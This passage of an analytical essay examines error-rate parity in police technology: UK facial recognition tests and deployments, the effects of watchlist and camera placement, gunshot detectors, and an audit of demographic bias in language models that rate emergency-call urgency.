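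An engineer could still force parity by discarding correct matches at random. At a threshold of 0.90, discarding 11% of those for Asian people and 5% of those for white people would lower t to 86.9% for everyone and leave f at zero, but the system would then miss people it had found. Using a separate threshold for each group loses fewer matches but requires the system to classify people by race. A better algorithm needs neither method. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* gives the laboratory's results for a rival product from the company Idemia, which had t = 100% and f = 0% for every group across a range of thresholds.

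The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, said in its *Summary* (2025) of the results that it had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It also pointed out that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every match. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. According to the Home Office, the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in f were large.

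Manual checks reduce errors but don't necessarily make error rates more equal across groups. If reviewers catch 90% of false matches in every group, f at the 0.80 threshold falls to 0.55% for Black people and 0.004% for white people, and the ratio does not change. Reviewers also miss some errors. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 after a false match, for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was, according to Doughty Street Chambers, whose barrister is acting for him. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026.

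Cognitec, which makes the tested software, told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The police were using version 5.5, and the current version was 5.9. In the data protection regulator's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the problem, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

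The police had already tried a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully argued for keeping the biased setting because the more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. According to the news aggregator Briefly, which carries the story, the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, and police chiefs reversed the change a month after ordering it. So even when changing the settings could produce parity, the agency that chooses them may have reasons to prefer other settings.

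### What equal rates would deliver

Even when an agency makes t and f equal across groups, the lemma gives equal selection and hit rates only if the groups also have the same base rate, which for a camera system is the share of passers-by on the watchlist. Groups that offend equally often may still have different base rates. Police use crime data and intelligence to decide who goes on a watchlist, so a group that officers have investigated more closely may be over-represented on it.

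The effect of unequal base rates depends on f. In the table, t is 0.9 for everyone, and the second group in each pair has twice as many listed people among 100,000 passers-by.

| | f = 0.01, first group | f = 0.01, second group | f = 0.00002, first group | f = 0.00002, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed people | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| False alerts | 999 | 998 | 2 | 2 |
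| Selection rate | 1.09% | 1.18% | 0.092% | 0.182% |
| Hit rate | 8.3% | 15.3% | 97.8% | 98.9% |

Most of the less precise system's alerts are mistakes, so selection rates are similar across groups but hit rates differ. Hit rates are similar with the more precise system because almost all its alerts are correct, and the selection rate depends mainly on who is on the watchlist. An agency that uses a very precise system can therefore report near-perfect predictive parity regardless of who is on its watchlist.

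### From the test to the street

Essex Police have had the same live face recognition system tested twice, with different results. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 volunteers each walked past the cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of walks when their photographs were on the watchlist. When their photographs were not on it, the software matched them to one of 180,000 other images on 0.17% of walks.

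The false-alert rate was 0.54% for Black volunteers, 0.10% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. The laboratory judged that these differences were not statistically significant and that the system was equitable at this threshold. But there were only seven false alerts, from three people, and the published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them, in half of her walks. With so few errors, the test can show only that the evidence for a difference is weak, not that f is equal. At a threshold of 40, where errors are more common, the rates were 6.98% for Black volunteers and 0.30% for white volunteers, a significant difference.

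Real watchlists are much shorter than 180,000 images, and the laboratory assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to list size, which gives an f of about 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The laboratory also treats a significant difference between groups as acceptable if the worst-affected group has fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people, a limit taken from police guidance. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with a list of 18,000, which is over the limit, and about 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800, which is under it. If false alerts do fall in proportion, the ratio between groups is the same for both lists, so reporting parity fails for both.

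University of Cambridge researchers field-tested the same system in Chelmsford by having 188 actors walk past police vans. *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* (Biometric Update) reports that, at the same threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) reports that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of participants were. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time.

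Essex Police paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge findings. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force explains why it later resumed at the same threshold. The police chief scientific adviser had advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 except in exceptional cases. A threshold of 51 would have identified 1.7% more people, but he thought this did not necessarily justify 0.23% more false alarms. Corsight, the supplier, told the force that it had reduced the disparity. The force also says that neither study found disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' view that the pattern among the six was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

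The force also says its records show no demographic disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. Those records cannot reveal a gap in t, because they leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed. Hit rates would not reveal it either. In the laboratory's test, t was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but if one passer-by in 2,000 is on the list and f is 1 in 57,000, the hit rates are 96.4% and 96.1%.

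Since resuming, the force has scanned 353,000 faces and had 173 alerts, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The laboratory's rate for a short list would have led to about six false alerts, so f, like t, seems lower on the street. The supplier's changes may explain this, or poor views of faces in a crowd may make every kind of match rarer. But the total does not show that f is equal across groups. If one group accounts for 5% of the faces, its f could be as high as 1 in 5,900 and still be compatible with no false alerts in about 17,650 scans.

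Three features of a deployment could break a parity that held in testing:

- Location and image quality. In the laboratory's test, t ranged from 84% on one Oxford Street date to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. That range was slightly wider than the range across demographic groups. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly date than on any other, which contributed to the apparent gap between groups. On its website, Essex Police blame four earlier false alerts on poor images and say that the system now rejects these automatically.
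- The watchlist. The test list had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces. Suppose that false matches happen only within a group and that every comparison carries the same risk. A list with 1,200 photographs of one group and 600 of another then gives innocent members of the first group twice the false-alert rate, even though the algorithm is equally accurate for both. Essex Police do not routinely record the demographics of their watchlists.
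- The people searched for. In searches of the Police National Database, a false match harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be wrongly returned as the best match, at a threshold of 0.7, if the people in the footage had the same demographic mix as people whom the police arrest. Black women are 1% of those arrested but would make up 9% of the false matches, and white men are 69% of those arrested but would make up 29%. With equal numbers from each group in the footage, the figures would be 37% and 4%.

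### Where the cameras and microphones are

The placement of cameras matters even if a system has the same error rates for everyone who passes them. Suppose 30% of one group's members and 10% of another's walk past police cameras, and the software recognises 90% of listed people in both groups. Among all residents, t is then 27% for the first group and 9% for the second, and f is also three times as high for the first. This is proportional over-reporting, which leaves the hit rate unchanged if base rates are equal. An auditor who compares only the people at each camera site would find reporting parity, because the comparison starts after the police have chosen the sites. Similarly, an analysis of recorded incidents starts after someone has become suspicious.

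Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that police in London use live facial recognition disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities, and that it leads mainly to arrests for theft, not violent crime. A precise algorithm would not resolve either criticism, since both concern where police take the cameras and whom they look for.

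Gunshot detectors differ from cameras because their alerts identify a place rather than a person. The software has no information about anyone's race, so group can matter only through where the microphones are, what other noises occur there and whom officers find when they arrive. An agency could measure t and f by firing test shots and setting off fireworks, but equal values of t and f across areas would not guarantee equal hit rates. Suppose a detector reports 90% of gunshots and 10% of other loud noises. In an area with 50 gunshots and 950 other noises, it sends 140 alerts, and 32% are correct. In an area with 50 gunshots and 1,950 other noises, it sends 240 alerts, and 19% are correct. Residents of the second area would meet officers responding to false alarms about twice as often.

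Officers who find no shell casings or victims may have arrived after someone fired a gun and left, a problem that also affects "founded" codes for 911 calls. So if officers never mistake other noises for gunfire, the proportion of alerts for which they find evidence is a lower bound on the hit rate.

### Language models that prioritise calls

A language model can also decide how urgent a call to the police is. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on this task in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They note that US call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. Their urgency scale runs from 1 (no officer needs to attend) to 5 (dangers that require specialised personnel), so a change from 1 to 2 can decide whether the police come.

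The researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts. In the pairs about race, the only difference was whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man or gave no racial description. The pairs about religion added Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and the pairs about gender changed a man to a woman. Every model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 ratings. The researchers instructed the models to judge only the incident.

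| Type of cue | Average size of shift, English | Average size of shift, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 levels | 0.176 levels |
| Gender | 0.079 levels | 0.154 levels |
| Race | 0.109 levels | 0.055 levels |

Nearly all of the effect came from ambiguous calls. The average shift was 0.015 levels in the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and 0.207 in the nine ambiguous ones, such as loitering or an abandoned bag. A person described in an ambiguous call is more likely to be innocent, so this kind of bias would probably affect f more than t.

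The shifts went in both directions. Mentioning Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the urgency of a call about a bag left at a subway station by 0.385 levels in English, but lowered the urgency of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating of the monument call by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Chinese. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the average rating by 0.22 levels in English. The same description slightly raised the rating of a call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar. A lower rating is not necessarily a benefit, because it would delay help for the caller being followed.

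The race comparison does not directly test reporting parity, which would require comparing "a Black man" with "a white man", since adding any detail to a description might change a rating. The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The models ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, and the 30 repetitions consisted of ten phrasings used three times each, so they provide closer to ten independent observations than 30.

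The models differed greatly, with an average shift of 0.269 levels for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick, so choosing a different model is one way to reduce bias, much as choosing a different threshold is for face recognition. Guey and colleagues have published their code and scenarios so that agencies can test a model before adopting it. A centre that takes calls in several languages would have to test the model in each language, because the size and direction of a model's shifts in English predicted those in Chinese only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.45 for race and 0.30 for gender.
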